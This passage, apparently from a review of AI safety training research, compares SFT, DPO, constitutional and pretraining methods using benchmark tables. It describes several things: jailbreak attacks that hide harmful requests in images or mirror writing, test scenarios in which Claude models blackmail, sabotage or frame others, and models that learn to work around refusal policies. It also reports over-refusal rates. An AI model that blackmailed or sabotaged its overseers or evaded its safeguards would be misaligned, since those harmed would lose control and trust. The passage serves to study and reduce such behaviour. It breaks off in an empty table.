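| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Base | 0.4 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| | After SFT | 1.5 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| | Finished | 0.5 | 7.8 | 83.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Base | 5.7 | 45.9 | 3.0 |
| | After SFT | 6.8 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| | Finished | 2.1 | 7.0 | 52.5 |

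Only the first Apertus model made nearly all its safety gains during SFT. SFT greatly reduced OLMo 3's toxic text, but the model's handling of the multilingual harmful requests improved only after SFT. The second Apertus model scored about as well before post-training as after it. Its base version also refused many harmless requests in other tests, which suggests that it had already seen examples of refusals.

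Base models are hard to score because they often continue a request instead of answering it. On XSTest, the judge could score fewer than half of the replies from the base versions of Apertus-8B and OLMo 3. A low rate for a base model may therefore mean only that it rarely produced a recognisable answer. The gain credited to the first stage of post-training is measured against that rate, so it is uncertain too.

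Another experiment by Neuwinger and colleagues is closer to a controlled removal of training stages. They trained three versions of Apertus-8B (the base model, the developer's SFT checkpoint and the finished model) on their own SFT data, then applied DPO to each. Before this training, the finished model had an attack success rate of 10.3% on their multilingual version of HarmBench and refused 10.3% of the matching harmless requests. The table shows the rates outside English after the new training.

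| Starting point | Attack success after SFT | Attack success after DPO | Over-refusal after SFT | Over-refusal after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.3% | 1.5% | 13.5% | 7.7% |
| Developer's SFT checkpoint | 2.9% | 1.3% | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| Finished model | 3.0% | 1.4% | 13.4% | 6.3% |

The developer's entire post-training made almost no difference to attack success once the model had been through the new SFT. The finished model was fairly safe without any of the new data, so the original post-training was useful, but the new SFT repeated its effect. The new SFT also relied on the post-training of another model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, which wrote the refusals and the helpful answers.

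Here DPO made the model safer and less inclined to refuse harmless requests, whereas the DPO stages in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had reduced safety. The difference is probably due to the data. Neuwinger and colleagues built all their pairs from safety prompts and the model's own answers to them. Each pair contained a refusal and an answer that complied, with the refusal preferred for harmful requests and the compliant answer preferred for harmless ones. About nine in ten pairs used harmless requests, which would explain why over-refusal fell so much. They also added a small SFT term to the objective, so this was not quite standard DPO.

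The same recipe worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B. SFT on Meta's finished model cut attack success from 15.9% to 1.7%, and DPO left it at 2.0%. Over-refusal rose from 4.5% to 14.1% with SFT and fell back to 5.3% with DPO. SFT therefore provided the protection against attacks, and DPO mostly reversed the over-refusal that SFT had caused. Attack success was already so low after SFT that DPO had little room to reduce it, so this result is weak evidence about how DPO affects responses to harmful requests.

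### Removing either stage

To find out what each stage can do alone, researchers have to train the model once without SFT and once without reinforcement learning. Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025) did both in *Think-Reflect-Revise*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text. In the SFT stage, the model imitates examples that contain a first answer, a check of that answer against a safety policy, and a revised answer. In the reinforcement learning stage, it earns a small reward if its first answer is safe and a larger one if the revised answer is safe.

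The table shows the share of safe responses to three attacks that hide harmful requests in images. In the hardest attack, MML-Mirror, the request appears as mirror writing inside a story about a video game.

| Training | Average of three attacks | MML-Mirror |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 81.6% | 59.5% |
| SFT only | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| Both | 98.9% | 97.0% |

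Either stage alone achieved most of the average gain. Reinforcement learning alone improves the untrained model by about 38 percentage points, but removing it from the full pipeline lowers the score by only about 9. The two stages' effects overlap, much as those of behavioural activation and cognitive restructuring did in the RESiLIENT trial. If the Gemini pipeline has a similar overlap, its later stages could look unimportant in Google DeepMind's test even if they can make a model safe without SFT.

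Weng and colleagues conclude that both stages are indispensable. That claim is too strong for the average result, where SFT alone reached 90%, but it is more reasonable for MML-Mirror, where reinforcement learning alone left two in five responses unsafe.

The comparison between the stages also mixes the effect of the training objective with the effect of the data. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the SFT examples using policies that GPT-5 drafted, while the reinforcement learning stage used prompts from another project. The SFT-only model could therefore learn from policies that weren't part of the RL-only model's training.

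Those examples may have mattered most against MML-Mirror. Even after both stages, the model's first answer to this attack was safe less than 40% of the time on average across harm categories, but its revised answer was safe over 90% of the time. Most of the protection therefore came from checking and correcting bad answers. SFT showed the model how to do this step by step, whereas a model trained only by reinforcement learning had to learn by trial and error how to check effectively.

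## What in the training data does the work: good behaviour, reasons or written principles?

Weng and colleagues' SFT examples combined a policy check with a corrected answer, and either part could have taught the model to resist mirror writing. Researchers can find out which part matters by keeping the training method fixed and changing what the examples contain. Kutasov and colleagues did this at Anthropic while trying to stop Claude from blackmailing people.

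### The right action, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing, each of which gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Its misalignment rate began at 22%. They attribute this mainly to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools.

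The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these, and a judge model removed the transcripts in which Claude took the unethical option. SFT on about 10,000 of the rest reduced the misalignment rate only to 15%, although every transcript showed Claude resisting a very similar temptation.

For the next version, they also instructed Claude, while it wrote its responses, to be open about its uncertainty, respect established rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this instruction before training and again kept only the transcripts with good behaviour. This time the misalignment rate fell to about 3%.

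Claude rejected the unethical option in both sets of transcripts but explained itself differently in each. In a published example without the extra instruction, it analyses at length the shortcomings of a rival AI that assesses damage to ships, then decides not to sabotage the rival. In an example with the instruction, it lists its ethical obligations, notes that altering performance data would be falsification, and plans to object through proper channels. The researchers had turned off Claude's private thinking for all the datasets, so these explanations were part of the visible response.

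The amount of data doesn't account for the difference. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results.

### Advice to people in a dilemma

In the next dataset, a user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one published example, a power grid's cybersecurity architect asks how far to raise the limit on defences that act without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure. It says the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to make human approval faster.

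These conversations look very different from the blackmail test, yet 3 million tokens of them improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues then examined the steps that produced the conversations. Claude first drafted a user's request based on part of Anthropic's constitution, then rewrote it. Next, Claude answered the request, with instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. The table shows the results when they left out either round of rewriting.

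| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None of these datasets | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, full procedure | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the requests | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

Without the final rewriting, training reduced the misalignment rate by only three points, to 19%, even though the data still contained ethical dilemmas and Claude was still instructed to follow the constitution when it answered. Thoughtful-sounding advice about ethics was therefore not enough, and the larger reduction came from something the final rewriting added to the answers.

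Rewriting the requests seems to have contributed little, since 2% is within the margin of error of the full result. But as in other dismantling studies, the remaining steps may have compensated for the one removed. A good rewrite of the answer might make up for a clumsy request, in which case improving the requests could still help a developer who doesn't rewrite the answers.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran the models through a held-out evaluation, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, ahead of models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Training on those scenarios had lowered the score on the test but had not reduced misalignment on the held-out measures.

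Something similar happened when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, on test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

### Are reasons the active ingredient?

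Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. Their results fit that conclusion, but rewriting an answer to match a constitution changes more than its reasons. The rewritten answer may also be clearer and more detailed, recommend something else, or express different values.

The most serious alternative explanation is the values named in the extra instruction for the test-like scenarios. It asked for honesty, respect for rules and deference to people, which is roughly what the blackmail test measures. A model could learn from the resulting transcripts that Claude leaves important decisions to people without learning any argument for doing so. Kutasov and colleagues found that the combined instruction worked better than instructions naming only one of these values. This suggests that the values contributed something,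 although the combined instruction also asked Claude to think carefully.

The published ablations don't include two datasets that would help separate these explanations. In the first, Claude would rewrite the advice to be clearer and more thorough, without seeing the constitution. If the misalignment rate stayed near 19%, general quality could not be the cause. In the second, Claude would keep the recommendations and values of the finished answers but delete the explanations. If the rate stayed near 1%, the model didn't need the reasons.

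A more capable writer can't be the cause, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the weak and the strong versions of the advice and was also the model the researchers trained.

Another of their experiments improved behaviour without adding any reasons. They gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 some SFT, then trained it with reinforcement learning on safety exercises. In the ordinary exercises, a user makes a harmful request and the developer gives the model brief instructions or none. The researchers added tool descriptions and more elaborate developer instructions to some exercises, but left the user's request unchanged. The model never needed the tools, yet its behaviour in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios improved faster when these exercises were mixed in.

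The improvement was small but statistically significant. The tools and the developer instructions changed together, so either could have caused it. One plausible explanation is that a model trained only on plain conversations learns to be careful in those, and that even useless tools make the training look more like agentic work. If so, some of what looks like better ethical understanding may come from training on a wider range of situations. Anthropic's training on documents and stories about well-behaved AIs adds another kind of variety.

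### Long reasoning, short reasoning and none

If reasons help, more reasoning might help more. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tested this with SFT on four models that reason before they answer. Each model trained on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests disguised with common tricks, plus 100 harmless requests. The responses came in several versions:

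- DeepSeek-R1's usual long reasoning
- long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 under instructions to identify risks and refuse at once, without considering alternatives
- short reasoning by GPT-4o
- a checklist, in which GPT-4o marked the request against eight categories of unsafe content
- no reasoning, only the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request"

The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over plain harmful requests and two kinds of attack.

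| Reasoning in the examples | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B | Qwen3, 14B | Qwen, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| Usual long reasoning | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| Long reasoning with instructions | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Short reasoning | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Checklist | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| No reasoning | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |

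Short reasoning and the checklist did about as well as the better kind of long reasoning. Each figure comes from only 50 questions asked in three ways, so a gap of a few points means little. The checklist contains hardly any argument, just a brief verdict under each of several headings such as harassment, self-harm and privacy, yet it cut attack success to between 2.7% and 7.3%. To refuse harmful requests, a model seems to need some cue to consider whether a request is harmful, but not a sophisticated account of why.

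DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning did much worse, although every response had passed a safety filter that checks both the reasoning and the answer. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to examples where the reasoning rejects the harmful request but wavers over the trick around it, such as a demand to play a character. When they removed the examples with any other flaw, the 7-billion-parameter model did not improve. When they removed the wavering examples as well, attack success fell from 45% to 21%. The safety filter had roughly doubled the share of wavering examples.

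So examples can show the right action and plenty of reasoning and still teach the wrong lesson. Kutasov and colleagues' first set of transcripts may have had a similar fault, since in them Claude weighed its rival's weaknesses at length before doing the right thing.

However, the instructions for the better long reasoning changed several things at once. They also told DeepSeek-R1 to begin its final answer with "Sorry" whenever it refused. A model that has learned to start with that word may be more likely to continue with a refusal, regardless of its earlier reasoning.

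Zhang and colleagues argue from the last row of the table that at least a little reasoning is essential. This is true for three of the models but not for Qwen3-14B, which reached its lowest attack success rate with no reasoning. Qwen3 models can already answer without thinking first, which may have made it easier for this one to learn the stock refusal. But the training also lowered its score on a programming test from 63.9% to 25.9%.

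The version without reasoning is also a poor control, because it replaced a thousand varied refusals with a single sentence. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the reasoning by deleting it from the short examples and keeping GPT-4o's varied final answers. Nguyen and colleagues' plain SFT models, trained on varied answers without written reasoning, became a good deal safer on StrongREJECT, though less so than models trained with reasoning.

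Reasoning about other subjects doesn't have the same benefit. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, SFT on long solutions to maths problems substantially raised the attack success rate of three base models. The trained models tended to produce reasoning that justified answering harmful requests, and the researchers suspect the models had learned to treat a refusal policy as another obstacle to work around. *SafeChain* (2025) reports a similar loss of safety in a model that DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on long reasoning.

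When Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model without the 100 harmless requests, attack success fell to 2% or less, but the model refused up to 54.7% of the harmless requests in XSTest. When they included the 100 requests, it refused at most 12%, and attack success was between 4.0% and 7.3%. The harmless training examples also came from XSTest, so the improvement might be smaller on unrelated requests. Still, adding one harmless example for every ten harmful ones changed over-refusal far more than the length of the reasoning did.

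### How much do the written principles matter?

Constitutional methods also let researchers test the effect of written principles separately, by changing the principles and nothing else. In the original Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles the model used to revise its harmful answers, and found no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were. They expected more principles to produce more varied answers, which would help in the later reinforcement learning, but did not measure this.

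The first revision removed most of the harmful content, and later ones slightly raised the answers' harmlessness scores from a reward model trained on human judgements. That model is less reliable at high scores, so the later gains are uncertain. Helpfulness scores fell with each revision.

Large models hardly needed to write a critique before each revision. When Bai and colleagues read their largest model's critiques, many were inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. A model can evidently improve an answer without correctly explaining what was wrong with it. This doesn't contradict the Anthropic team's later findings on ethical reasoning, because the assistant learned only from the revised answers, not from the critiques.

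These tests scored the revisions, not models trained on them, so they are weak evidence about the finished assistant. When Bai and colleagues let the judging model reason step by step before choosing between two answers, the finished assistant seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Training the reward model on the judge's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing verdicts had a clearer effect, giving much better results when the judge did not reason step by step.

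Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether one general principle could replace several specific ones in a constitution. They trained two reward models on the same questions and the same pairs of answers. For the first, a judging model chose the better answer using principles written against five specific traits, including a stated desire for power and a stated desire for self-preservation. For the second, it used nine wordings of a single general idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Only the principles differed, so the comparison isolates their effect unusually well.

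The reward model based on the general idea was only slightly worse at spotting the unwanted traits than the one based on specific principles. It was weakest at detecting an AI's insistence on its own identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). On ordinary questions about harmful content, it did better than the other model. Both needed 175 billion parameters to recognise most of the traits, and smaller versions trained on the same choices often failed.

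Broadening the set of questions also helped. A third reward model, which used the general idea with the broader set, was consistently better at recognising ordinary harm than the one with the narrower set.

Kundu and colleagues then used the broader version, with added human judgements of helpfulness, to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They compared it with an assistant trained on an ordinary constitution, from the same starting model and with the same training prompts. People who talked to both found them equally helpful and almost equally harmless. The assistant trained on the general idea was much less likely to say it wanted power or feared being shut down. This comparison isolates the effect of the principles less well than the one between the first two reward models, because the reward models used to train the assistants had learned from different questions as well as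 different principles.

When Kundu and colleagues left out the helpfulness judgements, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps. It scored as the safest of the three assistants on an automatic measure of harmfulness, but human raters, who were told to mark down evasive answers, eventually rated it less harmless than the other two. The helpfulness data thus had a large effect on how safe people judged the assistant's behaviour to be, although it contained no safety principles.

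The words "best for humanity" don't mention bombs or blackmail, so a general principle like this can do this well only if the judging model already knows a great deal about what is good for people. Kundu and colleagues consider this convenient but also a drawback, because it leaves important moral questions to a model whose judgements are hard to inspect.

### Training on 15 principles instead of 58

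Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (*C3AI*, 2025) trained assistants on a full and a shortened version of Anthropic's constitution. Llama-3-8B chose between pairs of answers to 11,230 requests, judging each pair by a principle drawn at random from either all 58 principles or a subset of 15. The researchers selected the 15 using a statistical method from psychology that shortens questionnaires by removing largely redundant items. They then used ORPO to train a version of Llama-3-8B on each set of choices.

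| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting disguised harmful requests (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |

The shorter constitution did at least as well on two tests and almost as well on the third. So many of the 58 principles were unnecessary, at least when the others were present.

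A second test raises doubts about whether the models had learned the principles. Kyrychenko and colleagues had Llama-3-8B compare the trained models' answers with the original model's, using each of the 58 principles in turn. The trained models won only about 46% of the time. They did well on some principles, such as avoiding aggression, and badly on others, such as sensitivity to ethics. The two trained models also had nearly the same strengths. On caution about medical advice, the model trained on all 58 principles won 62.0% of comparisons, and the model trained on 15 won 63.3%, although that principle was not among the 15.

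The judge may partly explain these low scores. When Llama-3-8B judged harmlessness data by a single principle, its choices matched people's 56.4% of the time on average, again compared with 50% for guessing. But the same judge provided the training labels. If those labels were so weakly related to human preferences, it is surprising that training on them made the models noticeably safer.

ORPO relies mainly on imitation, so the models could have become safer by learning the general style of the answers in the dataset, regardless of which ones the judge preferred. Kyrychenko and colleagues could check this by training a model on randomly chosen preferences. If it improved just as much, the principles would not explain the improvement.

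### Teaching the policy itself

OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the written policy itself. OpenAI argues that inferring the rules from examples takes more data and leads to mistakes in borderline cases.

In its headline results, OpenAI compared o1, which it trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 model was better at refusing disguised harmful requests and refused fewer harmless requests. It differed from the other models in many ways besides having learned OpenAI's policy, so the comparison can't show how much learning the policy contributed.

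More recent experiments suggest that detailed rules are not the most useful part of the training data. According to *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), referring models to a detailed code of rules only sometimes made them safer and consistently made them less helpful. The researchers think a long list encourages a model to match requests against its entries, so the model refuses harmless requests that resemble an entry and misses dangerous ones that don't. Training on simple rules with worked cases made models safer and reduced over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues' checklist also supports this view, since its eight headings are a very short policy.

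CADA, a new training method, uses reinforcement learning on reasoning that the model writes itself. Comparing it with ordinary deliberative alignment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the form of the rules, because the training procedure and the source of the reasoning also differ.

Training models to copy written reasoning may not be necessary either. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning made two reasoning models safer than SFT on any of three collections of written safety reasoning, and it preserved more of their general reasoning ability. The two methods used different training data, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Kim and colleagues had already found the same ranking when both methods used the same prompts.

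Even a model that has learned to reason about safety can revert to its earlier unsafe behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) fine-tuned six smaller "student" models on reasoning written by seven "teacher" models. They sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many of the requests on which a student had failed, more than half of its answers were safe. The student had apparently learned how to respond safely but did not do so reliably.

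The unsafe answers were closer to what the student would have written before the training. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to pick the safest of the eight answers, choosing the one for which the student's internal signals before and after training differed most. On average, this reduced attack success by 28% to 35% across three sets of harmful requests, but it also somewhat reduced general ability. The method also worked on students that had gone through reinforcement learning. The written reasoning had therefore added a safer way of responding without fully replacing the original one.

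### Who wrote the answers

In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, larger teacher models gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but their students were sometimes less safe than those of smaller teachers. Smaller teachers did more damage to their students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student's score on general tests fell by about half after it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

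Zhang and colleagues also had different models write the reasoning from the same instructions. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the choice of writer made more difference than the length of the reasoning. Attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time when DeepSeek-R1 wrote long reasoning and 14.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. With short reasoning, the rates were 7.3% for GPT-4o and 14.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

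The choice of model that generates the answers can matter even when the answers are used only to train a reward model. Kundu and colleagues generated pairs of answers with models of three sizes and kept the questions, the principles and the judge the same. Answers from the smallest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, produced the best reward model, possibly because they were more varied.

In the most systematic test, a DPO study by Wang and colleagues, six small models became safest when they learned from their own responses. The table gives the attack success rates for four of the seven kinds of preference pair. The same reward model picked the best and worst responses for the second and fourth columns of figures. The human-labelled pairs came from the original dataset.

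| Model | GPT-4o's response preferred to the model's own | Best and worst from 11 models | Human-labelled pairs | Best and worst of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 66% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 39% | 41% | 29% |

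Each model did better with its own responses than with the mixed pool, but the margin was large only for the Llama models and perhaps Qwen2.5. For the other three models it was three points or less, which is too small to interpret with 100 test requests. The first two columns of figures differ by much more, 26 to 47 points, although both used responses from other models.

In the first column, GPT-4o always wrote the preferred response, so a model could learn to identify that response by its style, as Wang and colleagues suspected. In the mixed pool, any model's response could be preferred or rejected, which made style a less reliable clue. A reward model was also used to choose the better response in the mixed pool, whereas the first procedure assumed that GPT-4o's was better. This difference may account for some of the gap.

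Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in a similar set of pairs, where human-chosen responses from the dataset were preferred to the model's own. Attack success with these pairs was 51%. It was 49% after matching the responses' average length, 60% after removing odd formatting, and 53% after matching their relevance to the request, so none of these obvious differences was the cause. Across all the datasets, models were safest when a simple classifier could tell preferred from rejected responses moderately well. If the classifier could separate them perfectly, the model could rely on superficial features, and if it could barely separate them, the pairs probably contained too little information about safety.

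This explanation requires a rejected response for comparison, so it doesn't apply to SFT. Neuwinger and colleagues, for example, made Apertus much safer by SFT on answers written by a Gemma model. Using a model's own responses also doesn't guarantee good data. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both versions of Kutasov and colleagues' advice, and the misalignment rate was 19% with its first answers and about 1% with its rewrites.

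## How much comes from the base model and from training that is not about safety?

A small number of well-chosen examples can make a model much safer, which suggests that the model may have been able to behave safely before fine-tuning. If so, the base model could be the strongest factor the methods share, and SFT, RLHF, DPO and constitutional methods might be different ways of bringing out the same behaviour.

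### Does safety training select or teach?

A base model's training data includes polite refusals, books on ethics and instructions for picking locks, and the model can continue a text in the style of any of them. According to the **selection hypothesis**, safety training mostly makes one of these styles the default and adds little that the model couldn't already do. The RLHF objective fits this hypothesis because its optimal solution only rescales the probabilities that the reference model already assigns.

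In 2023, *LIMA* popularized the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format or style to use with people. Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed this as the **superficial alignment hypothesis**. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning, and people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

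The paper's evidence on safety is thin. Only 13 of the training examples were about safety, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, which suggests that fine-tuning selected behavior the base model had already learned. But the model safely handled only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, so learning a helpful style had not taught it which requests to refuse.

More recent versions of the hypothesis are about characters instead of styles. In 2026 Anthropic described a persona selection model, in which a language model learns to portray many kinds of characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

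If training only selects among behaviours the base model already has, a large enough sample of the base model's responses should include the trained behaviour, and this can be tested. The Allen Institute trained the OLMo 3 base model on maths problems by reinforcement learning. The trained model solved more problems than the base model, both on the first attempt and within 32 attempts. *Olmo 3* interprets this as a sign that training extended the model's initial abilities, though the base model might have solved the same problems in 1,000 attempts. Declining a request takes much less skill than solving a competition problem, so selection is a more plausible explanation for refusals than for mathematics.

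### Restoring safety with 30 prompts

One experiment in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* used so few training prompts that it's hard to see how they could have taught the model much. VibeThinker-3B is a small model that its developers built from Qwen2.5-3B and trained heavily to reason. It gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers trained it on 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, with an added instruction to refuse the harmful ones. On 200 other harmful requests without that instruction, its unsafe rate was then 9.9%.

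This looks like selection, because the model can already give safer answers with the instruction, and training makes them more common without it. Training used only about 30 prompts but a lot of feedback, since the researchers graded about 90,000 responses, or 3,000 for each prompt.

They used evolution strategies, a different method from those described so far. At each step they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scored the copies' answers, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better copies. They also pulled the weights back a little towards their starting values. Without this pull, and with everything else the same, the unsafe rate was 13.8%, which was not clearly different from the untrained model's. The pull therefore lowered the unsafe rate by about 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.1).

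Few experiments have removed a pull towards an earlier model so cleanly. The pull may help by limiting random changes caused by noisy scores. However, the researchers trained each version only once, and had already used the same 200 requests to check earlier runs. A pull is also not enough by itself. When they trained another copy with GRPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) and a penalty for drifting from the original model, its unsafe rate was still 15.2%. That run used different prompts and far fewer responses, so we can't tell from it which algorithm is better.

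### The same safety data on different models

If the base model matters, the same training should affect different models differently. In *Beyond SFT*, researchers fine-tuned two models on STAR-1, a collection of written safety reasoning, and scored their answers to adversarial questions from 0 to 1. The score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose by 0.39, while that of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview rose by only 0.02.

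Granite's safer starting point can't fully explain why it gained less, because the DeepSeek model overtook it, so Granite evidently had room to improve. The researchers suspect that the STAR-1 data suited the DeepSeek model better, since DeepSeek-R1 generated both the reasoning in STAR-1 and the examples previously used to train the smaller DeepSeek model. To check this, they measured how well each model predicted the least predictable 60% of the words in STAR-1, and the DeepSeek model predicted them better.

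That supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and either difference could have affected both the surprise and the safety gain. Rewriting the same reasoning in Granite's own style and repeating the training would be a better test. If the researchers are right, the gain comes from how well the data matches the model, so it shouldn't be credited to either alone.

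Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, avoided most of these differences by making several starting models from one. They took a partly trained version of OLMo-2-1B, which had seen about 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and continued pretraining six copies for another 500 million tokens each. The copies read different material:

- ordinary web text
- web text chosen with a different quality filter
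- discussions of values and of how AI should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of them
- mathematical web text
- artificially generated educational text

All six models then went through the same SFT, which included some safety examples, and the same DPO on ordinary preference data. After SFT, they scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability, so a developer testing them at that stage would have had little reason to prefer any one.

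DPO then made all the models less likely to refuse, but by different amounts. The table shows how far the refusal rates of two of them fell, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests.

| Last material in pretraining | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

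The safety text thus preserved about eight points of refusal, although it had not made the model refuse more after SFT. Filtered web text and mathematics did not preserve refusal, and educational text preserved some on two of the three sets. The discussions of values contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but had no consistent effect, so the model probably wasn't just copying refusal phrases.

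The order of the training data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal on XSTest fell by 34.8 points for the copy trained on the safety text last and by 50.7 points for the copy trained on it first, about as much as for a model never trained on it.

The retained refusals seem to reflect a general tendency to refuse, and they were not a clear improvement in safety. The model trained on safety text also refused harmless requests more often, and a separate classifier's scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' responses were.

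The effect may also be negligible in a commercial model. When Lu and colleagues used the same 500 million tokens on a version of the model already trained on 4 trillion, the protection fell to about half a point. If the effect depends on safety text's share of pretraining, a developer would need about 40 billion tokens of it to match the original 1% share.

### Stories and documents about well-behaved AIs

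Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got much larger effects from similar amounts of text. They argue that where safety training leaves a gap, as Claude's did for agentic work, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect. Many stories about AI end badly, and the model may treat a test scenario as the start of a dramatic story.

They tested part of this account by changing the assistant's name. In a scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when its name was Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to a particular character, as the persona version of the selection hypothesis predicts. It doesn't show that the behaviour under other names came from science fiction, because any behaviour learned in training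 might weaken when the prompt is less familiar.

The researchers then tried to change the expectations themselves. They trained a base model on fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, then ran SFT on ordinary conversations. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios. Even 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misalignment compared with SFT alone. A much larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

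Since the conversations used for SFT were the same, the improvement must come from the added documents, but it's less clear which aspect of them was responsible. The comparison model skipped the document stage, so it also received less training. A better control would be trained on an equal quantity of stories about something else, as in Lu and colleagues' study. Kutasov and colleagues wrote many of their later stories to show an AI with good psychological health, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

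Some of their other results suggest that content matters. Documents in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts reduced misalignment more than other formats did. Models that could recall more of the constitution tended to blackmail less, but these models were trained on different amounts of text, which could have affected both.

The training didn't fully remove the difference between the model and the character. The researchers got different answers when they asked what Claude believed and what the model itself believed, even with the commercial model Claude Opus 4.5.

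The gains from document training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them with document training, and trained all four on tasks designed to make them harmless. The three document-trained versions kept their advantage. However, these tasks rewarded safe behaviour, so they were unlikely to undo the gains. A harder test would use rewards unrelated to safety.

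Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train their small web-text and safety-text models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both models reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model.

### Reinforcement learning without safety data

Arithmetic training made those models less safe, but training without any stated safety goal can also make models safer. The Allen Institute trained five models, called RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the OLMo 3 base model, without SFT or DPO first. All five used the same algorithm but different tasks and rewards. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested all of them. The table's last column gives the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the benchmark's own judge classified as fulfilled.

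| Task | What earned a reward | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
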